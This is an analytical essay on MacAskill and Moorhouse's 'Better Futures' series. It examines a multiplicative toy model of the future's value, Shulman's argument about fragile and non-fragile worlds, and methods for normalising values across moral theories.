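At this point in the essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse call the 99.9th percentile "best feasible", although they define a best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile. With five factors, a future at the 99.99th percentile is worth about 0.64 of a perfect one. A mostly-great future must be worth at least half of that, or 0.32, and only about 0.6% of futures are. The table extends the calculation to more factors as an illustration.

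| Factors | Expected value (perfect future = 1) | Median (perfect future = 1) | 99.99th percentile (perfect future = 1) | Expected value (best feasible future = 1) | Share of futures at least mostly-great |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.009 | 0.64 | 0.049 | 0.6% |
| 10 | 0.00098 | 0.00006 | 0.11 | 0.009 | 0.08% |
| 33 | 1.2 × 10^-10 | 6.5 × 10^-15 | 1.4 × 10^-7 | 0.0008 | 0.02% |

With 33 factors, the expected value is about a ten-billionth of a perfect future but nearly a thousandth of a best feasible one. The two fractions differ so much because a best feasible future is only the best in ten thousand, and with 33 factors even that one does badly on many of them. MacAskill's illustrative figure of 10% for Flourishing falls between the model's results for three factors (14%) and four (8%), so that figure doesn't require many factors.

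### Wealth and chronic pain

MacAskill and Moorhouse offer two analogies. In the Forethought essay they note that individual wealth is roughly lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. Multiplying many independent factors produces about that shape, since the logarithms add up and sums of many independent quantities tend towards a bell curve. Among people who care about wealth, those who do well on every contributing factor, luck included, end up hundreds of times richer than those who do well on most of them. (The paper they cite, by Clementi and Gallegati, is about income.)

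This example shows that when factors multiply, doing well on most of them can be far worse than doing well on all of them. But it is weak evidence about the value of the future. Talent and luck cause a fortune, whereas happiness and freedom are supposed to be part of what makes a world good, and causes may combine in a way that the parts of a good world do not. A lognormal distribution also doesn't show that many different factors are at work, because fortunes that grow by a random percentage each year become roughly lognormal even if people differ only in their rate of return.

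The other analogy concerns wellbeing. A person's life might go well in every respect, including relationships and material comfort, except that they have chronic pain or severe depression. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that this person's wellbeing might be much closer to a typical person's than to that of someone who does well on every factor.

This is more relevant, because it is a judgement about value itself. But someone who adds up the parts of a good life could agree, if they gave pain enough weight. The two approaches differ on how much good a cure does. Suppose pain gives a life a score of 0.3 on one factor, and a cure raises the score to 1. On the multiplicative view, if the product of the other factors is 1, the cure adds 0.7. If their product is 0.2, because the person is also poor and lonely, it adds only 0.14. On the additive view, the cure does equal good in both cases. Many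 people would find that more plausible than the idea that it does five times as much good for the more fortunate patient.

The example also provides little evidence about scores near zero. A life that is good apart from chronic pain is usually still well worth living, which suggests a moderately low score.

### Multiplying, adding and the weakest link

The model's results are pessimistic mostly because it multiplies the scores. If the value of the future is instead the average of the five random scores, about 62% of futures are mostly great, compared with 0.6% when they are multiplied. If the value is the lowest of the five scores, about 6.5% are mostly great. With N factors, the expected value under this last rule is 1/(N + 1), so with 33 factors it is 1/34 of a perfect future, compared with a ten-billionth under multiplication.

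MacAskill and Moorhouse's best case for multiplication is total utilitarianism, which values a future by the number of beings times their average welfare. On this view, even an enormous future is worth almost nothing if the wrong kind of beings fill it. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that people who care less about scale might also see happiness, autonomy and diversity as goods that depend on one another. A world of happy, free clones could fall far short of the ideal, and so could a world of happy engineered drones of many kinds. These examples count against simply adding the factors together, but the weakest-link rule explains them as well as multiplication does.

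Philosophers disagree about whether value and moral status are additive. Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, challenged the idea that an act's moral status is the sum of separate contributions from each relevant factor. Schwarz, in *Is value additive?*, defends the view that a thing's total goodness is always the sum of the goodness of its features, while acknowledging that this view seems unpopular in ethics and economics. Even if Schwarz is right, a sum can also be a product of other factors. For example, total welfare is the sum of welfare across individual lives, which equals the number of lives multiplied by their average welfare.

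Comparing pairs of worlds cannot show whether value is the product of the factors' scores or the sum of their logarithms, because both methods rank all certain outcomes in the same order. They differ only in how they rank gambles, which MacAskill and Moorhouse also use to define quantities of value. Suppose there are two factors, and one option is a future certain to score 1 on the first and 0.5 on the second. The other option is a coin toss between a future that scores 1 on both and one that scores 0.5 on both. If scores multiply, the certain future is worth 0.5 and the toss is worth 0.625. If value is the average score, both are worth 0.75. Anyone who thinks that value multiplies must therefore prefer the toss, but the example of the clones and drones gives no reason to prefer either option.

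### Where the scores come from

The essay gives no argument for uniform scores, which are a convenient choice for a toy model. If the factors are independent, the expected value depends only on their average scores. Brobin (2026), in *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, gives the example of ten factors that each score 0.9 and multiply to 0.35. Five factors with uniform scores bring the expected value down to 0.03, but it takes 33 factors with an average score of 0.9 to do the same. The number of factors therefore implies very little about the expected value without an estimate of how badly each is likely to go.

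Distributions with the same expected value can also look very different. If each of five factors has an even chance of being perfect or worthless, the expected value is still 1/32, but 3% of futures are perfect and the rest are worth nothing. *The Case For Trying To Make Good Futures Better* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) uses a simpler model in which a surviving humanity has a 10% chance of a near-best future and every other future is 1% as good. Flourishing is then about 11%, roughly twice the figure for five uniform factors, but about 16 times as many futures are mostly great. The model resembles the pattern MacAskill and Assadi call dichotomous in their Forethought paper, with futures either extremely good or comparatively worthless. Multiplying uniform scores leaves many more futures in between.

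The low end of the distribution deserves more scrutiny than the essay gives it. A uniform score has a 10% chance of being below 0.1, so with five factors there is a 41% chance that at least one is. Such low scores are realistic on some moral views. A hedonist might give almost no value to resources that produce no experience, and a footnote to the Forethought essay says that the vast majority of possible uses of resources seem to have essentially zero value. But MacAskill and Assadi's example of the car shows that even if most possibilities are worthless, worthless results need not be likely when people are trying to make something good. One reader commenting on *Against Maxipok* finds it intuitive that most things that could be locked in, and that lead away from the best outcomes, leave less than 10% of the possible value, but gives no estimate of how often this would happen.

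The model gives a much higher expected value if very low scores are impossible. If each of five scores is uniform between 0.5 and 1, for example, the expected value is about 29% of a best feasible future, six times as high as with uniform scores between 0 and 1. MacAskill and Moorhouse have good reasons to think that scores near zero are possible on many moral views, but the model's pessimistic result depends on such scores being common.

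Independence is also doubtful, because the same institutions and people would influence many of the factors. As Moorhouse pointed out on the forum, a stronger positive correlation between factors raises the expected value of their product even if none of them improves on average. Some factors may instead be negatively correlated, which lowers the expected product. With fixed resources, for example, a larger population may leave less for each person, so a high score for size could come with a low score for welfare.

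### What counts as one factor?

The number of factors depends on how finely someone divides the subject. A diagram in the Forethought essay shows five, including digital welfare, population ethics and diversity. But the essay discusses well over a dozen possible errors and describes its list as very far from exhaustive.

Suppose the treatment of digital minds counts as one factor, with an average score of 0.5. Someone else might split it into two factors, the legal rights of digital minds and how well their lives go. If each of these also has a uniformly distributed score averaging 0.5, their average product is 0.25, so the expected value of the future halves even though nothing about the world has changed. Splitting all five factors this way would reduce the expected value from 1/32 to 1/1,024.

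To avoid this, the product of the rights and welfare scores would have to be uniformly distributed. One way to do this is to give each score an average of about 0.71 instead of 0.5. More generally, the more finely someone divides a subject, the less damage each part should usually do when it goes wrong. Scores can therefore be uniform under one way of dividing the subject but not under every way.

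MacAskill and Moorhouse say that the factors should be "relatively independent", but this requirement does not determine how many factors there are, because rights and welfare might be independent of each other. It would be better to estimate, for each proposed factor, how much value the future would lose if that factor alone went wrong, and how likely that is. These estimates would give each factor its own distribution, and the number of factors would no longer matter much in itself.

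### Futures worse than extinction

In the toy model, even the worst future is worth slightly more than zero. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum called this a major mistake, because humanity could fill the universe with suffering wildlife, deny digital beings any moral consideration or punish wrongdoers excessively. If futures like these are likely enough, increasing humanity's power could do harm.

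In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse agreed that the series does not discuss negative futures. He said that he and MacAskill left them out to keep the argument focused on making good futures better, not because they consider them very unlikely or unimportant. That is reasonable for an essay, but it makes the model's expected value hard to use. In a note to the series' *Supplement*, which sets out the model of Surviving and Flourishing, MacAskill and Trammell say that risks of astronomical suffering affect the value of the future given survival. Those risks are therefore part of Flourishing, which the toy model is meant to illustrate. Another note suggests that on some moral views, preventing an existential catastrophe could be bad even if the future is better than extinction in expectation, because the worlds most at risk of catastrophe may also be most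 at risk of vast suffering.

Allowing negative scores for every factor does not work, because two negatives multiply to a positive. A world with two moral horrors, each scoring −0.5, would be worth 0.25. The product makes sense only if a single factor, such as the quality of lives, can be negative while the others measure things like size and duration. But if that factor is uniform between −1 and 1, its average is 0, so the expected value of the future is 0 however many other factors there are. Raising the score for size would make good futures better and bad ones worse.

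We can also start with the whole distribution of value instead of building it from factors. In *S-risks, X-risks, and Ideal Futures*, OscarD (2024) drew distributions that cover positive and negative values across many orders of magnitude, and matched them to different priorities, including preventing extreme suffering. This approach handles negative futures more naturally than multiplying factors does, but it doesn't explain why a future would have one value or another, as the factors are meant to.

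### Hundreds of factors

The same critic argued that MacAskill understates the implications of his view. If there are hundreds of factors, the average future might achieve only 10^-20 of the value of a near-best one. Work on flourishing would then be astronomically more important than work on survival, and would probably remain more important even if it were extremely difficult.

With uniformly distributed scores, about 66 factors are enough to reduce the average future's value to 10^-20 of a perfect future's. Its value is about 0.3% of a best feasible future's. If Surviving is 80% and Flourishing is 0.3%, perfect flourishing would gain roughly 1,300 times as much as perfect survival. That ratio is very large, but it is within the range of MacAskill and Trammell's own table, which goes as high as 9,801.

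With hundreds of factors, the scale stops working. OscarD anticipated the reason when he asked whether most of the value might lie in the best 0.01% of futures. Those futures account for about 0.2% of the expected value with five uniform factors and about 42% with 33. With 200, they account for almost all of it, and the expected value is more than 400,000 times the value of a future at the 99.99th percentile. Flourishing would then be above 400,000, although MacAskill and Trammell treat 1 as its ceiling. The *Supplement* notes that a future can in principle be worth more than 1, but their comparison between survival and flourishing makes no sense if the average future is worth more than 1.

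The division between survival and flourishing also becomes unclear well before that. With 33 factors, more than 97% of futures are worth less than a thousandth of a best feasible one. If something made such a future permanent this century, MacAskill and Trammell would count it as a failure to survive. Much of the work on getting individual factors right would then count as work on Surviving, and the critic's contrast between survival and flourishing would no longer apply.

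MacAskill came closest to addressing the number of factors in a reply to Shulman, in the comments on his and finm's summary. He accepted that with 100 factors people would still get many wrong after any intervention, but said that with five they might not. He suggested that the best opportunities may lie in worlds where value is the product of relatively few factors.

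## Carl Shulman's comparison of fragile and non-fragile worlds

In his comment on MacAskill and finm's summary, Shulman considered what anyone could achieve if value were a product of many factors.

Shulman compares fragile worlds, where doing badly on any one of many factors loses most of the value, with non-fragile worlds, where general forces tend to make all the factors go right together. A fragile world with very many factors is "hyper-fragile". The general forces Shulman mentions are greater wealth, better bargaining and improvements in people's ability to work out what is true.

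Another of Shulman's forum comments suggests how this might happen. If AI develops well, he thinks it likely that people will become vastly richer while cultured meat and humane farming become very cheap. Advice from superintelligent AI systems would then lead to worldwide bans on farming that makes animals miserable, and robots could look after wild animals at negligible cost. People would need to care only a little about animals for this to happen, because they would have to give up so little. Animals are a favourable example, though, because decisions about population size or distant galaxies involve far more resources, so people who disagree about them may not all be able to get what they want without larger sacrifices.

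Shulman's argument has six steps:

1. In a hyper-fragile world, the expected future is worth a minute fraction of the optimum, so there is a great deal to gain.
2. Any one intervention corrects only a few of the factors.
3. Many factors therefore remain wrong afterwards, and the future is still an extreme failure.
4. In a non-fragile world, the factors come right together unless something disrupts the process, so success there secures the optimum.
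5. Securing the optimum is worth far more than multiplying a minute fraction by ten.
6. The best opportunities therefore lie in preventing a catastrophe that would disrupt a non-fragile world, such as a permanent dictatorship with terrible or bizarre aims.

Shulman leaves step 2 unstated. He also assumes that disruptions are a real danger in non-fragile worlds and that people can do something about them.

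In step 5, Shulman's example of a gain in a hyper-fragile world is a rise from 10^-10 to 10^-9 of the optimum. This tenfold improvement adds only 9 × 10^-10. In a world where a disruption would make the future worthless, a one in a billion chance of preventing it and securing the optimum adds slightly more, 10^-9. About 33 uniform factors give an expected value of 10^-10. Perfecting one of them doubles the expected value, so a tenfold improvement means perfecting three or four and leaves about thirty unchanged.

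These are fractions of a perfect future. The previous section instead measured against a best feasible future, and the average future with 33 factors was worth nearly a thousandth of that. But that calculation assumed that the world was certain to be fragile. If there is even a one in a thousand chance that the world is non-fragile and reaches the optimum, the top one in ten thousand futures all reach it. A best feasible future, as Forethought defines it, is then a perfect one, and the average hyper-fragile future is worth only about 10^-10 of it.

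The argument also affects the comparison between Surviving and Flourishing. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the world is non-fragile and certain to reach the optimum, and a 90% chance that its value is the product of ten uniform factors. Flourishing is then about 10%, the figure in Forethought's main example, and perfect flourishing would add about 0.9. That gain lies in the fragile worlds, and perfecting only one of the ten factors would add 0.0009, about a thousandth of it.

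*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, the forum post that imagined hundreds of factors, reaches the opposite conclusion from Shulman about work on flourishing because it measures how much value is missing, while he measures how much of that value a realistic effort could recover. Shulman's measure is more useful for deciding what to do.

### A break-even calculation

Shulman's conclusion depends on how likely it is that the world is non-fragile, but he gives no probability for this. If non-fragile worlds are unlikely enough, work on single factors could still do more good in expectation.

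To illustrate, let q be the probability that the world is non-fragile, and suppose that otherwise its value is the product of N uniform factors. Suppose also that an effort has the same small chance, ε, of succeeding at either of two tasks. One is preventing a disruption that would have made a non-fragile world worthless. This gains the whole value of the future, so its expected gain is qε. The other is perfecting one factor in a fragile world. This raises the expected value there from 2^-N to 2^-(N−1), a gain of 2^-N, so the expected gain is (1 − q)ε × 2^-N. Dividing the first gain by the second gives

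q × 2^N / (1 − q).

The two tasks are equally valuable when q is 1/(1 + 2^N).

| Factors in the fragile world | Gain from perfecting one factor there | Ratio of gains at q = 10% | Value of q at which the gains are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.9 | 11% |
| 5 | 0.031 | 3.6 | 3% |
| 10 | 0.00098 | 114 | 0.1% |
| 33 | 1.2 × 10^-10 | 950 million | 1 in 8.6 billion |

Given a 10% chance of a non-fragile world, perfecting a factor is slightly better than preventing a disruption if there are three factors. With ten factors, preventing a disruption is over a hundred times better, and with 33 its advantage is far larger still.

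The result also depends on the factors' average score. If ten factors average 0.9 instead of 0.5, perfecting one of them adds about 0.039, and the ratio at q = 10% falls from 114 to 2.9. Shulman's argument is therefore overwhelming only if the fragile world is doing very badly. If a world with many factors is doing fairly well, the two kinds of work are much closer in value.

### MacAskill's replies

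The table gives some support to MacAskill's first reply, that the argument is weaker with five factors than with 100. With five factors, the ratio is only 3.6, so a modest difference in difficulty between the two tasks could reverse it. Perfecting one of the five factors would also be a large improvement, raising the share of futures above the "mostly-great" threshold from 0.6% to about 3% (with the threshold unchanged).

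The toy model only partly supports MacAskill's suggestion that a world with relatively few factors is a "sweet spot for impact". In the model, the gain from perfecting one of N factors is 2^-N, which is largest when there is only one factor and halves with each one added, so there is no reason to prefer five factors to two. The model has a sweet spot only in the sense that a world with nothing wrong offers nothing to fix.

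MacAskill also pointed out that in worlds where society has already got every factor right except one, people could secure the full value of the future by correcting that one. Step 3 of Shulman's argument would not apply in those worlds. How much this matters depends on how common such worlds are.

A simpler model gives an idea. Suppose that each of N factors is either right, with probability p, or wrong, and that a single wrong factor makes the future worthless. Guaranteeing one particular factor matters only if it would have been wrong and all the others are right. The chance of that, and so the expected gain, is

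p^(N−1) × (1 − p).

The derivative of this expression with respect to p is p^(N−2) × (N − 1 − Np), which is zero when p = (N − 1)/N. For a given number of factors, the gain is largest at this value of p, where on average exactly one factor would go wrong.

| Factors | Gain if p = 0.5 | Best value of p | Gain at that value | Chance that all factors come right without help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.80 | 0.082 | 33% |
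| 10 | 0.00098 | 0.90 | 0.039 | 35% |
| 100 | 8 × 10^-31 | 0.99 | 0.0037 | 37% |

MacAskill's point can therefore hold even with 100 factors. If each has an even chance of being right, guaranteeing one of them achieves practically nothing. If each is 99% likely to be right, guaranteeing one adds about 0.37% of the whole value of the future. But in that case almost everything comes right without help, and there is more than a one in three chance that everything does. Such a world has much more in common with Shulman's non-fragile worlds than with his hyper-fragile ones. MacAskill's reply is a good reason to work on single factors in worlds that are already close to success, but it does little to defend such work in hyper-fragile worlds.

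Someone who wants to exploit near misses also has to know which factor will fail. With 100 factors, each 99% likely to be right, there is a 37% chance that exactly one is wrong. Someone who could wait, see which one it was and correct it would raise the chance that all 100 are right by 37 percentage points, a hundred times as much as someone who had to choose a factor in advance. Waiting doesn't help if the mistake becomes permanent before anyone recognises it, and many of the errors that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe are hard to notice.

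MacAskill next suggested improving all the factors together. He develops this idea in *How to Make the Future Better*, the series' essay on practical steps, where he argues that putting responsible people in charge could improve decisions on many issues at once. A footnote there shows that spreading a fixed total amount of improvement evenly among the factors does more good than concentrating it on one.

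With five uniform factors, for example, perfecting one raises its average score from 0.5 to 1 and the expected value of the future from 0.031 to 0.063. Spreading the same improvement equally across all five raises each average from 0.5 to 0.6 and the expected value to 0.078. Perfecting one factor always doubles the expected value, while spreading the improvement never multiplies it by more than about 2.72, however many factors there are. The advantage of spreading therefore makes little difference in a hyper-fragile world.

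Broad improvements greatly increase the expected value of a hyper-fragile world only if they are very large. Raising the average score of all 33 factors to 0.6 brings the expected value to about 5 × 10^-8 of the optimum, which is still an extreme failure. Raising them all to 0.9 brings it to about 3%. It is hard to imagine anything achieving this except a transformation in how society reasons and settles disagreements, which is among the forces that Shulman expects to make a world non-fragile.

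Shulman compares tinkering with fragile worlds to protecting non-fragile ones, but people might also be able to make a fragile world non-fragile. In the break-even model, moving one percentage point of probability from a ten-factor world to a non-fragile world that reaches the optimum adds almost exactly 0.01 to expected value. Cutting the overall chance that a disruption ruins a non-fragile world by one percentage point adds the same amount. Better reasoning and bargaining are partly things people build, so there is no obvious reason to treat the kind of world we live in as fixed. Moorhouse suggested the next day that making the factors more correlated could look like averting the kind of disruption Shulman had described.

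MacAskill's last reply was that it matters why a good outcome would be easy. It could be easy because of convergence, in which future people come to hold the right moral view and act on it. MacAskill thinks Shulman's argument works in that case, and says that he and Moorhouse make a similar one in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, the third essay in the series. It could also be easy because the correct moral theory is undemanding, for instance because value has a low ceiling. The argument then requires comparing what is at stake on different moral theories. MacAskill thinks it would be a big mistake to assume that the distance from 0 to 100% matters equally on both.

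This objection limits Shulman's argument but doesn't refute it. The forces he lists, such as better reasoning, make it easier for people to reach a good future but don't change what counts as one. Shulman thanked MacAskill but didn't address any of the replies in that thread.

### Where the value lies and what is likely

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had made a related argument six years earlier. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, an interview from August 2019 with a group that studies how advanced AI might develop, he said that most problems cannot each destroy 10% of the future's expected value. If there were many such problems, there would be no value left. A hundred of them would reduce it to 0.9^100, or about one part in 38,000. Christiano used this as a reason to start out sceptical that a failure to make AI systems try to do what people want would be so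 costly. (He still put the cost at about 10% after considering more specific arguments, though he called that number made up.)

A reader of a summary of the interview did not see why anyone should assume that much value was left, since the future might be bleak and there might be a hundred such problems. The reply was that we can be unsure which kind of world we are in and still know which kind should guide our decisions. A robust world, with none of these problems, would hold tens of thousands of times as much value as a fragile world with a hundred. So unless we are very confident that our world is fragile, we should plan mainly for the possibility that it is robust.

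This reply is essentially Shulman's argument, but it supports a different conclusion from the one in the interview. Christiano had been discussing how likely a given problem is to be very damaging. The reply is about which possibilities matter most, and it can hold even if the world is almost certainly fragile. Another participant in the discussion gave the example of someone falling from a 90-storey building. Most of the expected value lies in the possibility that there is a net below, however unlikely that is.

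In the earlier example, there is a 10% chance that the world is non-fragile and reaches the optimum, and a 90% chance that it has ten uniform factors. The non-fragile possibility accounts for 99% of the expected value. One participant wanted summaries of Christiano's view to label such shares of expected value "value-conditioned probabilities". Another objected that this isn't what "probability" means. The objection seems right, because the label makes it easy to read the 99% as a forecast. Someone who accepts Shulman's argument and devotes a career to preventing disruptions should still put 90% probability on being in a fragile world, where that work secures almost none of the possible value.

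The argument therefore gives no reason to be more optimistic. Anyone who accepts it still needs separate evidence about how likely people are to converge.

One participant asked whether the kind of uncertainty matters. In the first case, half of all worlds are robust. In the second, either nearly all are robust or nearly all are fragile, and we don't know which. The reply was that if the two possibilities in the second case are equally likely, our own world still has a one-half chance of being robust, and our actions have the same expected value. This is correct for someone who simply maximises expected value. The difference might matter to someone who dislikes risk, because in the second case nearly everyone's efforts across all these worlds would succeed or fail together.

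### Whether non-fragile worlds leave anything to do

If non-fragile worlds reliably turn out well, there may be little in them for anyone to prevent. A participant in the same discussion observed that if such worlds turn out well whatever people do, we should give them no weight in our decisions and concentrate on the fragile ones. Similarly, if a net would save the person falling from the building however they landed, the possibility of a net gives them no reason to do anything.

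The break-even calculation hides this problem by assuming an equal chance of success at both tasks. It is more realistic to separate the size of the danger from the effect of the work. Let d be the probability that a disruption ruins a non-fragile world if nobody does anything more about it. Compare work that removes a thousandth of that danger with work that has a one in a thousand chance of perfecting a factor in a fragile world. The ratio of the gains is now

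q × d × 2^N / (1 − q).

The table keeps q at 10%.

| Factors in the fragile world | Ratio if d = 20% | Ratio if d = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.009 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 23 | 1.1 |
| 33 | 190 million | 9.5 million |

With five factors, the conclusion reverses even if the danger is as high as 20%, so MacAskill's doubts about applying the argument to worlds with few factors are stronger than the first calculation suggested. With ten factors, the conclusion depends on how large the danger is. Hyper-fragile worlds, the ones Shulman discusses, still come out far behind even if d is only 1%.

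Shulman does not think such dangers are small. In another comment he puts the probability of disastrous outcomes from AI development at more than 10%. Elsewhere he argues that a war that destroyed NATO countries' economies could greatly affect the chance of permanent totalitarianism, in which one dictator's values might override what many other people could easily have had. These judgements are about the world in general, whereas d is the danger to worlds that would otherwise have gone well. The forces that make a world non-fragile, such as better reasoning and bargaining, probably also make wars and coups less likely. If most disruptions happen in worlds that were going to fail anyway, preventing one will usually save very little.

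So the worlds that deserve the most attention lie between the safest and the most fragile. The participant who raised the problem of perfectly robust worlds also described a world with a single serious danger, which removes 10% of the expected value if civilisation takes it seriously and 90% if it doesn't. Taking it seriously therefore gains 80% of what the future could be worth. If worlds like that are reasonably likely, they should dominate our decisions. They would fit Shulman's description of a win that something might disrupt, and they are close to MacAskill's worlds with only one factor left to correct.

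*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* advises anyone who is almost certain that people will converge on the correct moral view to work on survival. Shulman's advice is broader, since a dictatorship could ruin a convergent future without killing anyone. The two recommendations overlap more than they seem to, because a sufficiently bad permanent dictatorship would count as a failure to survive in Forethought's sense.

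### Small probabilities of a very large gain

An argument for concentrating on the possibilities with the most value can end up relying on very unlikely ones. Whether Shulman's argument has this problem depends on how probable a non-fragile world is. Christiano estimated in the interview with AI Impacts that good preparation might halve the expected loss from failing to align AI, from 10% to 5%, and that one more person could easily contribute a thousandth of that reduction, a gain of one part in 20,000. If such work made that much difference only in non-fragile worlds, and there was a 10% chance of being in one, the expected gain would be one part in 200,000. This is small, but people routinely take precautions against dangers less likely than that.

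With 33 factors, however, the same reasoning applies even if the chance of a non-fragile world is one in a billion. The formula from the first break-even calculation gives a ratio of 8.6 in favour of preventing disruptions. Someone who followed it would devote all their effort to non-fragile worlds while being practically certain that their own world was fragile. Many people regard this as fanatical, whatever the expected values are.

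A reader raised a similar worry in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*. If humanity will probably miss a near-best future whatever anyone does, the reader asked, why aim for one instead of steadily improving the society we have? Moorhouse replied that aiming for great futures is only a rule of thumb for finding actions with high expected value. He was sympathetic to the charge of fanaticism, and said the plan with the highest expected value isn't necessarily the right one. He also hoped the two approaches would lead to similar actions in practice, since concentrated power looks bad under both.

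Shulman could give Moorhouse's answer too, but it would change what his argument can establish. Preventing disruptions is a sensible priority for almost anyone who accepts the other assumptions if the chance of a non-fragile world is around 10%. But if that chance is one in a billion, a person can agree with every step of the calculation and still reasonably decline to act on it.

That person could still find plenty worth doing in a hyper-fragile world. Suppose that value is proportional to resources and that the optimum is an ideal civilisation around all 10^22 stars within reach. A future worth 10^-10 of the optimum is then as good as a trillion star systems put to the best possible use, and raising it to 10^-9 adds another nine trillion.

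## A safe option against an ambitious one: comparing stakes across moral theories

MacAskill accepts Shulman's argument if good outcomes are easy to reach because people converge on the right moral view, but not if they are easy because the correct moral theory is undemanding. Convergence concerns what people do, so the same moral theory applies whether or not people come to share the right view. A fraction of the optimum therefore means the same thing in both worlds, and Shulman can compare gains in them directly.

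If the uncertainty is about which theory is correct, the fractions no longer share a unit. Common-sense utopia might be worth 0.8 of a best feasible future on a theory that puts a low ceiling on value, and 0.0001 on a theory that has no ceiling. Humanity could easily secure most of the optimum if the first theory is true, but that doesn't mean more is at stake. The optimum itself may be worth less on that theory, just as 80% of one jackpot may be less money than 1% of another.

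Setting extinction at 0 and a best feasible future at 1 is harmless within a single theory. But doing this for several theories and then adding up the results assumes that the distance between those two outcomes matters equally on all of them. The theories don't support this assumption, because a theory's ranking of gambles fixes the ratios between its own differences in value, but not their size relative to another theory's.

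### Three theories and two options

In their Forethought essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse show how much the choice of units matters. They imagine someone who divides their credence, or degree of belief, equally between three utilitarian theories. One puts no limit on value in either direction. The other two set the same upper limit on how good a future can be, but only one of them also limits how bad it can be.

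| Theory | Worst future | Extinction | Common-sense utopia | Best future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbounded | −1 | 0 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| Bounded above and below | −1 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Bounded above only | −10,000 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |

The simplest way to combine the theories is to average their scores. Common-sense utopia then scores (0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8)/3, or 0.533, which makes it mostly great even though it is nearly worthless under one of the theories.

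MacAskill and Moorhouse then compare two options. The safe one has a 5% chance of eutopia, a 90% chance of common-sense utopia and a 5% chance of extinction. The ambitious one has a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. The next table gives their expected values, with eutopia as the best feasible future and dystopia as the worst.

| Theory | Safe option | Ambitious option |
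|---|---|---|
| Unbounded | 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.0001 = 0.05 | 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 |
| Bounded above and below | 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.77 | 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 |
| Bounded above only | 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.77 | 0.7 − 0.1 × 10,000 = −999.3 |
| Average | 0.53 | −333 |

The safe option is much better than the ambitious one, which is far worse than extinction. This result comes almost entirely from one theory's score for dystopia.

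### Other ways to choose the units

Philosophers call the choice of a common unit "normalisation". Instead of fixing the distance from extinction to the best future, we could fix the distance from the worst future to extinction, or from the worst to the best. MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest comparing the theories in pairs. The unbounded theory and the theory bounded only above agree about every choice that involves only bad things, so it is natural to suppose the worst future is equally bad on both. If the worst future scores −10,000 on the unbounded theory, the best future scores 10,000 on that theory. The two bounded theories agree about every choice between good futures, so the best future scores 1 on both.

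This method multiplies the unbounded theory's scores by 10,000 and leaves the other theories' scores unchanged. The safe option is then worth (501 + 0.77 + 0.77)/3, or about 167, and the ambitious one (6,000 + 0.6 − 999.3)/3, or about 1,667. The table gives the results for all four methods, with extinction set at 0. Values can be meaningfully compared only within a row.

| What the theories agree on | Safe option | Ambitious option |
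|---|---|---|
| Distance from extinction to best | 0.53 | −333 |
| Distance from worst to extinction | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Distance from worst to best | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Pairwise comparisons | 167 | 1,667 |

Another method divides each theory's scores by their standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread around their average. This gives every theory the same variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. MacAskill and Moorhouse find that the safe option then looks only slightly better than the ambitious one.

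Calculating a variance requires a probability for each outcome, and the ranking depends on those probabilities. Suppose, for example, that the best future has a probability of 10% and common-sense utopia 50%, with the remaining 40% divided between extinction and the worst future.

| Probability of the worst future | Safe option | Ambitious option |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| 0.5% | 0.66 | 0.64 |
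| 0.1% | 0.67 | 0.09 |

On the theory that is bounded only above, scores vary less when the worst future is less likely. Dividing them by this smaller standard deviation makes dystopia count for more. Nobody can estimate the probability of the worst future to within a factor of ten, and a tenfold change is enough to shift the result from modestly favoring the ambitious option to strongly favoring the safe one.

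### A bigger universe

MacAskill and Moorhouse reject every method that fixes the distance between two extreme outcomes, because the result depends on the size of the universe. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the part of the universe humanity could affect was over a billion times larger than they had thought. On the unbounded theory, this makes the best feasible future over a billion times better. If that future still scores 1, the score of any outcome of a given size must shrink by the same factor. Common-sense utopia would fall from 0.0001 to less than 10^-13, while its scores on the bounded theories would hardly change.

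Someone choosing between two policies with known effects would therefore give the unbounded theory less than a billionth of its former weight after learning that the universe is bigger than they thought. MacAskill and Moorhouse find this absurd, and it is hard to disagree, since the unbounded theory is the one on which size matters most.

Pairwise comparison avoids the problem, because a given amount of suffering counts the same however large the universe is. Variance normalisation avoids it only if the probabilities stay fixed. If people updated them in response to the news, the unbounded theory's scores would spread more widely, and dividing by the standard deviation would shrink them as before. Stuart Armstrong points out in *Best utility normalisation method to date?* that a related method gives total utilitarianism less weight in large universes and more in small ones.

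The remedy is to use the probabilities a person would assign before seeing any evidence, but these have to cover universes far larger than ours. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that this could count against their position. From a state of ignorance, an unbounded theory would do best if most of its influence were in worlds where people could create far more value than is possible here, perhaps an infinite amount. It would then have very little influence on what we should do. Fixing the probabilities in advance may therefore lead back to the conclusion that seemed absurd.

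### An equal say for every theory

The main defence of variance normalisation is Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. They want theories with equal credence to have equal influence on a person's decisions, and they argue that giving each theory the same range from worst to best doesn't achieve this. In their example, Sophie has 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism whose scores run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1% in an absolute ban on lying. She can save her family from a murderer at the door by lying. If both theories have the same range, one lie is as bad as ten billion lives of agony, and Sophie should tell the truth even if her credence in the ban is only 0.000001%.

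The ban gets so much influence because it places almost every option at one of two extremes, whereas the utilitarian theory places most options near the middle. Variance depends on the whole distribution, so using it reduces the ban's influence.

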